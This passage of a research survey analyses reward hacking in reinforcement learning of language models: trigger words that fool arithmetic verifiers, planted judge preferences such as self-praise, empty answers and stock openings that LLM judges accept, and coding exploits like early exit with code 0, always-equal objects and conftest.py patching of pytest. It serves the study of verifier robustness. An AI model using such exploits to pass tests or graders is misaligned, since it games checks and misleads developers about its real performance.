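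The break-even rule correctly predicts the final outcome of the 50% experiment but may be wrong about the early steps. A wrong answer containing "python" earned 0.5 on average and a correct one earned 1, so answers with the word averaged at least 0.5. The average answer at the start earned only about 0.2, so the rule predicts that the word should spread at first, then decline once honest attempts earn more than the code answers do. With the correct verifier, honest accuracy climbs to about 0.9, so the predicted decline fits the final outcome. If the use of "python" rose briefly before declining, the rule would fit the early steps too, and the rise might also explain the slight delay. If the word never became more common, the rule is wrong about those steps.

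Conditional advantage, as defined above, depends only on correct grades, so it has the same value whether the faulty verifier accepts the trigger always, half the time or never. This rules out Gupta and Joshi's alternative explanation that the conditional advantage is too low when the trigger works only half the time.

The break-even rule also leaves out a second effect of unreliable acceptance. When the verifier accepts every answer with "python", a correct answer containing the word earns no more than a wrong one. When it accepts wrong answers with the word only 80% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.8 on average. Among answers that contain the trigger, the verifier then behaves like one with random errors and a J of 0.2. This weak signal still rewards correct arithmetic, so a policy that has switched to writing "python" in every answer can still improve. At 50%,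 J is 0.5 and the signal is stronger. This would explain why Qwen recovered in the 80% run, and why the plateaus from "Certainly" and near misses were also less severe when the triggers were less reliable.

### Triggers that are hard to hit

Another planted error accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. Wide ranges were easier to exploit. With some of them, the false-positive rate rose to about 50% and true reward began to level off.

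The effect also depended on how easily the model could produce answers whose length fell in the range. The verifier was equally wrong about every range, but ranges around 300 consistently produced more false positives and worse plateaus than the others. With the correct verifier, the average answer length settles at about 300, so the model's ordinary answers already tended to fall in those ranges. To hit any other range, the model would have had to control the length of its answers, which is harder than adding a word.

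A second error in the same verifier can also stop a model from using a trigger. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with a rule that gave no reward to answers in English, even if they contained the trigger. Qwen switched to Chinese, as it had when the language rule was the only error, so it stopped writing "Certainly". Its training was delayed but didn't plateau. OLMo collapsed completely under the same two rules. The combined effect of the errors could not be predicted from their separate effects.

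### Errors that all point the same way

The conditional advantage applies to patterns in the text of an answer, and near misses involve a different mechanism. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% with both the one-sided verifier described earlier and the two-sided one. Training with the one-sided verifier still produced worse models, and the difference was larger for OLMo than for Qwen.

A verifier that accepts errors in only one direction could bias a model's guesses. If the correct total is 1,043.92 and the tolerance is 10% in both directions, the verifier accepts anything from about 940 to 1,148, so a policy that aims for the middle of the range to be safe is still aiming for the correct total. If the verifier accepts only errors on the high side, the range runs from 1,043.92 to 1,148, and the safest guess is about 1,096, which is 5% too high.

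### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A correct verifier is often too slow or expensive to use all the time, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use would be enough by alternating between it and the faulty verifier during training.

For errors that caused plateaus, using the correct verifier once every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the trigger word "python", training still collapsed at that rate, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse required using the correct verifier every second step, which would save a developer much less than using it every 10 steps.

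In most cases the trigger persisted, and the false-positive rate on the faulty verifier's steps still rose to 100%. The model learned to use the trigger and do the sum correctly in the same answer, an easy combination it had not found with the faulty "python" verifier alone. The faulty verifier then rewarded every answer and stopped influencing the policy, so all the remaining learning came from the correct verifier's steps.

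This also suggests why sparse correction failed against collapse. At an accuracy of 0.6%, at most about 2.4% of groups of four contain a correct answer, or one or two of the 64 groups in a step. The rest provide no learning signal even when graded correctly. Correct grading therefore has to begin while the policy still solves a reasonable number of problems honestly.

### How far the results extend

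Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, and the same errors led to the same types of outcome each time, although the plateau levels varied. Two other training algorithms, Dr. GRPO and SAPO, gave similar results, except that one near-miss run with Dr. GRPO began to decline slightly after about 200 steps at a plateau. OLMo3-32B, which is more than four times the size of the larger model in the main experiments, also showed delays with random errors, plateaus with "Certainly" and near misses, and a collapse with "python". Training lasted only 250 steps, so it gives weaker evidence of where the delayed runs would have ended.

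All of these checks used the same arithmetic task, and the effect of a trigger word can change with the task and the model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often several models wrote Python code on MATH-500, again with no way to run it. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in 65.0% of its answers. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 35.0% of those without. Qwen2.5-7B, a more general model from the same family, was right less often with code (39.9%) than without it (61.5%).

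Shao and colleagues then trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer contained the word "python". The same word wiped out Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in the arithmetic experiments, and this verifier is even worse than the one used there, because it also rejects correct answers that lack the word. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 went up, and within 20 steps it was using code in more than 99% of its answers. Other models improved little or not at all.

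Some of that gain may come from memory. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. But Shao and colleagues also found opposite effects without any training, by making each model begin its answer by saying that it would use Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who has a small set of problems with reliable answers could test a suspected trigger the same way to see whether it helps or hurts a particular model.

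The arithmetic experiments also barely test coverage, because every trigger word worked on every problem. They provide good evidence about discoverability and cost but little about exploits that work on only some problems. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers can have several interacting faults, which may depend on the problem as well as the answer. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, likewise contrasts these planted errors with those that come with a test suite already in use. Gupta and Joshi took their distinction between random and systematic errors from this one controlled study before applying it to the other work in their survey, so the distinction still needs support from verifiers with less artificial faults.

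## Planted preferences in a judge that scores by rubric

In the arithmetic experiments, a correct verifier was easy to write because each sum had one correct total. An answer to a medical question has no single correct form, so developers often score such open-ended answers by rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. For a question about a child's fever, the criteria might be that the answer asks the child's age and names the symptoms that require a doctor's attention. A judge scores the answer against the list. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric scoring as a standard method for tasks without verifiable answers.

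Judges can also reward features that no criterion mentions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. A real judge may have several such preferences at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao et al., 2026) therefore plants one preference at a time, in a setup called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

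### A bonus on top of a quality score

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets: VerInstruct, which contains instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, played both of two judges. The first judge scored each answer against the rubric, and the second only checked whether the answer contained the planted feature. The reward was

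$$R = S + \alpha b$$

Here S is the first judge's "clean" score, which stands in for true reward. The variable b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main runs.

There were four planted features:

- **Specific words**, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone**, meaning blessings or reassuring closing remarks.
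- **Self-praise**, such as a postscript declaring that the answer meets every requirement.
- **Format**, a fixed three-part structure.

Each run used one feature, and there were eight runs across the two datasets. The bonus was available on every prompt, so coverage was complete, as it was for the trigger words in arithmetic.

The faulty arithmetic verifier gave full reward to any answer with the trigger, however wrong, whereas the CHERRL bonus adds a fixed amount to the answer's clean score. Suppose four answers have clean scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Without a bonus, the best answer has an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. If only the worst answer contains the feature, its reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and its advantage to +1.68, while the best answer's advantage falls to −0.15.

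If all four answers contain the feature, subtracting the group mean removes the bonus and restores the original advantages. So in principle, a policy could include the feature in every answer and still learn from the rubric. But in the runs with exploitation, the clean score typically stalled or fell while the training reward kept rising.

The clean score is only an estimate of quality. Two members of the team scored answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same rubrics as the judge, so the check can't reveal faults in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong rubric judges can favour answers that judges without a rubric rate as worse overall.

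### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues combined two signals to determine when exploitation began, averaging each over five training steps. The first is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score. These differ only by the bonus, so the gap equals the size of the bonus, α, times the share of answers that receive it. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers contain the feature. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that match a fixed text pattern for the feature.

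The team set three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), giving 12 pairs. For each pair, they found the first step at which both the gap and the share reached their thresholds. They took the most common of these 12 steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

Onset here means the point at which the feature has become fairly common, so the policy may have sampled it long before. Team members also rated high-scoring answers without knowing which step they came from. In both self-praise runs, at least 90% of these answers from 10 to 30 steps before the onset range already contained some self-praise. That figure overstates how common self-praise was among all answers, because the bonus for self-praise raises an answer's score.

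A developer with an ordinary judge sees only the total reward, so Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for when exploitation began, without access to the separate scores. Its estimates for the six runs with exploitation were off by a combined 120 steps, of which 82 came from the gradual format run. Two simpler monitors, which looked at sampled steps one at a time, missed all three HealthBench cases. The comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

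### Features that already accompany good answers

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how long exploitation takes to begin and "exploitability" for how fast it grows afterwards. Both are outcomes of training. Earlier, this report used "discoverability" for the chance that the policy samples the exploit, which is one cause of an early onset. Their "exploitability" mostly reflects how hard a feature is to produce, especially how much skill it takes. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

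To explain the differences in onset, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature went together with success in the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset. They counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. Write g for the share of successful answers that contain the feature and u for the share of unsuccessful answers that do. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{g\,(1 - u)}{u\,(1 - g)}$$

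An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and a ratio below 1 means that it is less common. If 10% of unsuccessful answers and 5.6% of successful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.53. Like the conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments, the odds ratio measures how a pattern relates to true success, without counting the planted bonus.

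| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No exploitation | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
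| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | No exploitation | – | – |

Within each dataset, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself reinforces a feature that tends to appear in good answers, so the feature becomes common sooner. Such training doesn't reinforce a feature that tends to appear in poor answers, and may even make it less common.

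Six onsets from one model are weak evidence that a higher odds ratio goes with an earlier onset. If the two were unrelated, the three onsets in each dataset would still fall in this order in both datasets by chance one time in 36. Self-praise also has the lowest odds ratio and the latest onset in both datasets, so two of the six points may reflect a single fact about self-praise.

The size of the bonus is a further reason for doubt. If answers with the feature scored 0.1 lower than the rest on the rubric, the feature would still bring a net gain of 0.4. If they scored 0.1 higher, the gain would be 0.6, only 1.5 times as much, yet the latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest.

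Starting frequency could account for much of the remaining difference, and the odds ratio doesn't measure it. A feature found in 1% of good answers and 2% of bad ones has an odds ratio of about 0.5, and so does one found in 20% and 33%. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured starting frequency, using judges of maths answers and a smaller model. Multiplying it by the judge's acceptance rate gave the expected number of rewarded answers per step. When that number was twice as high, exploitation began in roughly half as many steps.

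The odds ratio may predict damage better than it predicts timing. The table reports scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct models and on HealthBench for the others. Training without a bonus raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. On HealthBench, the models trained with the word and tone bonuses scored slightly above the starting model, while the self-praise model scored well below it. All three VerInstruct models trained with a bonus scored below the starting model, and the self-praise model again scored lowest. This fits the arithmetic results, in which the triggers that caused collapse tended to accompany wrong answers.

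The problem might not have shown up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praise model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favours some of the same habits.

### Skill and the speed of growth

After the onset, every exploit except format on VerInstruct spread quickly, with the feature's frequency rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. To test whether format was simply harder to produce, Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature 300 times and had the second judge check the answers. The model succeeded 100% of the time for specific words, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise, and only 66% for format.

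This directly measures the handicap from limited skill, but only a single run links that handicap to slow growth. If the policy tried for the format every time and succeeded in 66% of attempts, it would earn an average bonus of 0.33 instead of 0.5. That one-third reduction seems too small to explain by itself why the format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, while specific words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Another possible cause is that VerInstruct prompts have their own constraints, and a fixed three-part structure may break some of them and lower the clean score.

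Timing and growth are also hard to separate, because a feature that spreads slowly takes longer to reach the thresholds and so has a late onset even if the policy sampled it early. Format, for example, rose from 20% to 30% between steps 171 and 311, so most of that rise came before its dated onset at step 301.

### Larger and smaller bonuses

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

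| Run | Bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Odds ratio, first 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Specific words, HealthBench | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Specific words, HealthBench | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

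They conclude that a lower odds ratio goes with a later onset at every bonus size, but their own figures don't support that. Format always had the later onset, but its odds ratio was lower only with a bonus of 0.5 and a window of 60 steps, and higher in the other five comparisons. In the run with a bonus of 0.5, the choice of window also moves the word feature's odds ratio from 0.78 to 0.91, so small differences between features mean little. The late onset of self-praise is the main part of the original pattern that remains.

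A larger bonus sped up the word exploit, which reached 20% of answers at step 139 with the smallest bonus and step 80 with the largest. The format exploit spread at almost the same pace in all three runs, reaching 30% of answers at step 311 or 312, so its earlier onset with a larger bonus may come from how onset is defined. If the gap thresholds stayed the same across runs, a gap of 0.10 requires a third of answers to contain the feature when the bonus is 0.3, but only a tenth when it is 1.0.

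Wang and colleagues take this steady pace as evidence that skill, rather than reward size, limits growth. The way GRPO calculates advantages could also explain it. In the group of four answers above, where only the worst contains the feature, that answer's advantage is 1.51 with a bonus of 0.3, 1.68 with 0.5 and 1.72 with 1.0. A larger bonus also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so once the bonus outweighs the ordinary differences in quality, increasing it further barely changes the advantage.

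### The two runs without exploitation

The policy never learned to exploit the planted preference for tone on VerInstruct or for format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that both features are rare in those settings, since few people end a reply to a formatting instruction with a blessing, and that the policy would have needed much longer to find them. They didn't test this hypothesis.

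Lack of skill can't explain the tone result, because the same model produced the tone in 98.7% of trials when asked and exploited it by step 68 on HealthBench. Lack of skill could have contributed to the format result, since format was the hardest feature to produce and spread slowly even where the model learned to use it.

The results of Lyu and colleagues make rarity a plausible explanation. In their main runs, the policy learned no pattern whose starting frequency and acceptance rate by the judge implied fewer than about two rewarded answers among the 256 in each step. Their judges gave all-or-nothing rewards for maths answers, so the same threshold may not apply to a bonus on a rubric score. A simple first test would be to sample a few thousand answers from Qwen3-4B before training and count how often each feature appears on each dataset. The rarity explanation would fail if blessings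 were as common on VerInstruct as on HealthBench.

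## Empty answers and stock openings that a judge accepts

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a weakness that nobody planted, unlike the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments and the judge preferences in CHERRL. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed it when one of their own training runs went wrong.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions collected from the web, with four sampled answers per question. The judge was a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which received the question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and output yes or no. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, which is older and simpler than GRPO but likewise makes rewarded answers more probable.

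During training, the model's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its entire answer was "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge accepted about 90% of the answers.

The run included a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.01. By the earlier estimate of b × ln(1/p), the penalty for switching to an answer with a starting probability of one in a million would be about 0.14, far less than the average reward of about 0.9 that the switch could earn.

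### Acceptance rates by judge

To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten fixed responses that answer nothing: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six stock openings, including the word "solution" in four languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them, averaged over the ten responses. GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH has competition problems, and AIME has harder ones. The overall figure also covers two benchmarks from other subjects, and the last column gives the highest rate for any single response on any benchmark.

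| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Overall | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
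| General-Verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. General-Verifier is the only judge in the table whose developers trained it specifically to check answers.

Larger judges don't reliably accept fewer empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them five times as often as Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest acceptance rate, but it was nearly useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

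Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. This judge's acceptance rate also falls as the problems get harder, which fits the explanation. But the rates for Llama-3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4 rise with difficulty, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

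### Why the exploit is easy to learn

These answers meet all three conditions for an exploit. They are easy to discover because a model that reasons step by step often starts with a stock phrase and only has to stop there. If the policy opens one answer in ten with "Thought Process:" and stops right after it in one of every 1,000 such cases, the exploit has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000. It would then appear about 12 times among the 120,000 answers in the run. An empty answer is simpler still, because the model only has to generate the end-of-answer marker as its first token.

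Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of problems, depending on the benchmark. By the break-even rule, honest attempts would need an average reward at least that high to stop the phrase from spreading.

A model can produce an empty answer or a stock opening in a few tokens, without any skill at the task. It gives up only the reward it would have earned from honest attempts, which is small when it solves few problems. An answer that stops at the opening is never correct, so true reward collapses as the model uses the exploit more often.

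"Certainly" was also a stock opening, but the models in the arithmetic experiments continued with the sum after writing it. This may be because their verifier accepted any answer containing the word, so stopping early didn't increase the reward. With a language-model judge, stopping early can increase the reward, because the judge can reject a wrong answer that follows the opening.

### Replacing an answer and adding to it

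Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measured how much harder it is to fool a judge when the answer also contains a wrong solution. They collected a large set of short strings that fool judges, and counted a problem as vulnerable if at least one string got a wrong answer accepted. Qwen3-30B was vulnerable on every problem when a string replaced the whole answer, but on only 23% when the string followed a plausible wrong answer. In the second test, the other Qwen and Gemma judges were vulnerable on at most 8% of problems, Llama-3.2-3B on 27.5%, and Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge, on 58.1%.

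Both tests overstate the risk from any one string, because each problem counts if any of several hundred strings works. But the gap suggests that a policy gains most from leaving out the solution.

Which test is more relevant also depends on what the judge receives. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge received only the contents of the last non-empty box in the answer, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. If a policy wrote a full solution but put a deceptive phrase in the box, the judge would therefore receive only the phrase.

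A string that fools a judge matters little for training if the policy never writes it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a perplexity of 100 means that each token had a probability of about 1 in 100. Li and colleagues report perplexities of 1 to 100 for their own strings, but of a million or more for strings that attackers build by mathematical optimisation. A three-token string has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at a perplexity of 10, but at a perplexity of a million the probability falls to about 1 in 10¹⁸, so no realistic training run would sample the string.

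A policy may never produce a string that fools its judge, even a fairly natural one. At least one of the collected strings fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of problems in three of the four benchmarks. But when Li and colleagues trained a small policy with Omni-Judge as the verifier, the policy never produced the strings that fool the judge, and training didn't collapse. A policy may also produce patterns that its judge rarely accepts. Lyu and colleagues found patterns in up to 4.4% of a policy's answers to hard problems, but their judge accepted them so rarely that they expected fewer than 0.17 rewarded answers per step and didn't think the training was worth running.

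### Training runs with no trick supplied

Li and colleagues also tested whether a policy would find an exploit by itself. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and didn't show the policy any deceptive strings. Each run had 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote four answers to each of four problems, which made 8,000 answers per run. They did ten runs with different random seeds, and then another ten on GSM8K.

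A run counted as collapsed if it produced at least 200 false positives. Five of the ten MATH runs and three of the ten GSM8K runs collapsed. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the false positives were empty answers. Others included repeated gibberish and fragments of the text that surrounds messages in a chat.

The threshold of 200 is only 2.5% of the answers in a run, so "collapse" means much less here than it did for the trigger word "python", as the results for individual GSM8K runs show. The table also includes ten runs with a retrained judge. Final length is the average number of words per answer over the last 30 steps.

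| Seed | False positives, original judge | Final length | False positives, retrained judge | Final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 100 | 9 | 121 |
| 1 | 275 | 40 | 13 | 97 |
| 2 | 36 | 242 | 6 | 185 |
| 3 | 70 | 212 | 19 | 37 |
| 4 | 25 | 142 | 32 | 149 |
| 5 | 5,629 | 0 | 68 | 0 |
| 6 | 144 | 135 | 24 | 126 |
| 7 | 95 | 125 | 67 | 88 |
| 8 | 236 | 34 | 15 | 47 |
| 9 | 77 | 69 | 12 | 105 |

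With the original judge, only the run with seed 5 came to rely heavily on the exploit, and it produced 85% of the false positives across the ten runs. The runs with seeds 1 and 8 crossed the threshold, but about 80% of the answers the judge accepted in them were correct, a slightly higher share than in the run with seed 7, which is counted as having avoided the exploit. The MATH runs were probably uneven as well, since they had a mean of 655 false positives but a median of only 168.

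Li and colleagues describe one MATH run in which the policy wrote coherent solutions until step 149. Its answers then shortened rapidly and were empty by step 170. Gupta and Joshi say that collapse generally took about 170 steps, but that figure comes from this single run.

It is unclear why the policy in the same run kept writing empty answers. The judge gave 216 false positives, of which 200 were for empty or nearly empty answers. If the policy wrote only empty answers for the remaining 330 steps, it produced about 5,280 of them, and the judge accepted only about 4%. Empty answers would then have been rewarded less often than honest attempts, which succeeded about 15% of the time in these runs.

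The policy may have been stuck. Four empty answers to the same problem are identical, so a deterministic judge gives them all the same reward, whether or not it accepts them. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy gets no signal to start solving problems again. This would explain why the policy kept giving empty answers, but not how it started giving them.

### Why half of the runs escaped

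Half of the MATH runs and most of the GSM8K runs avoided collapse even though an empty answer is easy to produce, and Li and colleagues don't explain why. All three GSM8K runs that crossed the threshold ended with shorter answers than the other seven, but this doesn't show what made the answers short.

Sampling luck is one possible explanation. If each run samples 8,000 answers, an exploit with a starting probability of about 1 in 11,500 would be absent from about half of the runs. It would almost certainly appear in a run of 120,000 answers, like the one that collapsed for Zhao and colleagues.

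Luck should matter less when the exploit is common from the start, and two other experiments fit this. In the digit-replacement task of Moya and colleagues, exploits made up about 56% of accepted answers before GRPO training began, and the share rose in all five seeds. Li and colleagues also trained their small policy with General-Verifier as the judge. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 answers in each were false positives. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, this judge often generated an answer of its own and marked it correct. A small model probably writes unfinished solutions often, so it wouldn't need luck to find this exploit.

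A policy that solves more problems may also be less likely to learn to exploit the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment three times with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which solved more problems. The runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold. In a group with several correct answers, an accepted empty answer gains little or nothing. But a model of the same size trained by Zhao and colleagues did collapse. They used a different judge, questions whose answers are harder to compare, and 15 times as many answers, so the two results don't contradict each other.

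A third possibility is that some runs drift towards empty answers without being rewarded for them. With seed 5, answers ended at zero words under both judges, although the retrained judge wrongly accepted only 68 of the seed's 8,000 answers. If the seed set the order of the problems or the early samples, something in them may have pushed the policy towards empty answers both times, and the judge then affected only how much reward those answers received. A match in one seed out of ten could easily be a coincidence. But on MATH, too, two of the ten runs with the retrained judge ended with answers averaging under 30 words, compared with five of ten with the original judge, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in six.

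The saved answers could help distinguish these explanations. If the runs where the exploit did not spread contain no empty answers, luck in sampling is the likely reason. If they contain many empty answers that the judge accepted, something else must have stopped the exploit from spreading.

### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by training it to reject answers that stop after the opening. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as a remark that the problem asks for the average of some donations. They labelled these openings as wrong, added them to the original set, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples.

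The repaired judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human graders about as well as the best judges in the comparison, so it wasn't just rejecting everything. Most of the improvement came from training on the original 160,000 examples rather than on the truncated answers. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the empty responses 12.6% of the time without any special training, and an earlier judge, which other researchers had trained from the same model on the original examples, accepted them 1.1% of the time. The truncated answers mainly removed the worst remaining cases, where the earlier judge's rate reached 11.5%.

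Simpler changes were less reliable. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked well for maths, but on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 50.1% of the empty responses, down from 62.3%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate for such responses from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

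Zhao and colleagues report no training run with the repaired judge, so the best evidence that retraining the judge protects a policy comes from Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B as a judge on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half a mixture of deceptive strings and ordinary wrong answers. None of the 20 runs with this judge reached 200 false positives. Accepted empty answers across the runs fell from 11,594 to 74, and the policy's accuracy during training rose from 15.4% to 19.0% on MATH and from 6.2% to 12.8% on GSM8K. These accuracies are rough, because the check counted an answer as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it.

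Retraining can only cover the kinds of mistakes the developer thinks to include. The truncated examples cover the openings of solutions, and Zhao and colleagues leave phrases from the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work, to future research. When Li and colleagues tried their own strings on the repaired judge, it accepted at least one of them on 9.6% of MATH problems.

A judge that is rarely fooled by a list of known strings can also fail in training. The same collection fooled General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of problems in every benchmark, and less often than it fooled the repaired judge on MATH and GSM8K. Yet every policy that Li and colleagues trained with General-Verifier collapsed. The strings didn't test how it handled the unfinished solutions that the policy wrote.

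## Early exits and overwritten tests in coding tasks

A stock phrase can't pass a verifier that runs tests, because it isn't working code. But the verifier has to run whatever code the policy writes, and that code can interfere with the tests instead of solving the task. A few lines of such code can pass the tests for almost any problem. These exploits earn reward about as reliably as the trigger words did in arithmetic, yet many models never find them.

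### How code can pass tests without solving the task

Programmers often write a test as an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a function's output differs from the expected value. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied coding environments with three weaknesses in this procedure.

The simplest exploit is an early exit, in which the program ends with exit code 0 before any assertion runs. Exit code 0 signals success, so a verifier that checks only the exit code counts the tests as passed.

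Another exploit targets the test's comparison between the function's output and the expected value. Python lets programmers define what equality means for a new type of object. If the policy's function returns an object that counts as equal to everything, it matches the expected value in every test.

A policy can also leave the tests unchanged and alter their reported results. The testing tool pytest automatically loads code from a file called conftest.py, so a policy that can write this file can change each test's recorded result to "passed", even if the test failed.

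Other studies use a fourth exploit, in which the policy replaces the function that runs the tests with one that always succeeds.

All four exploits are input-independent. The same lines would pass the tests for a sorting function and for a route planner, so coverage is close to 100%. The exploits take some knowledge of testing tools but very little code. Since coverage and reward are nearly fixed, models differ mainly in how likely they are to write a working exploit during training.

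### Describing the exploits in documents or prompts

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to exploit its verifier also misbehaves in unrelated situations. They trained models on Anthropic's own coding environments. Some models learned about the exploits from hints in the prompt. Others first trained on synthetic documents (machine-written articles, blog posts and research papers) that describe the exploits.

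Anthropic's models and environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open ones in March 2026. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, and the models could use all three loopholes.

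In the prompted runs, the instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them with most of the KL penalty strengths the team tried. In the document runs, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 documents describing them. Both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

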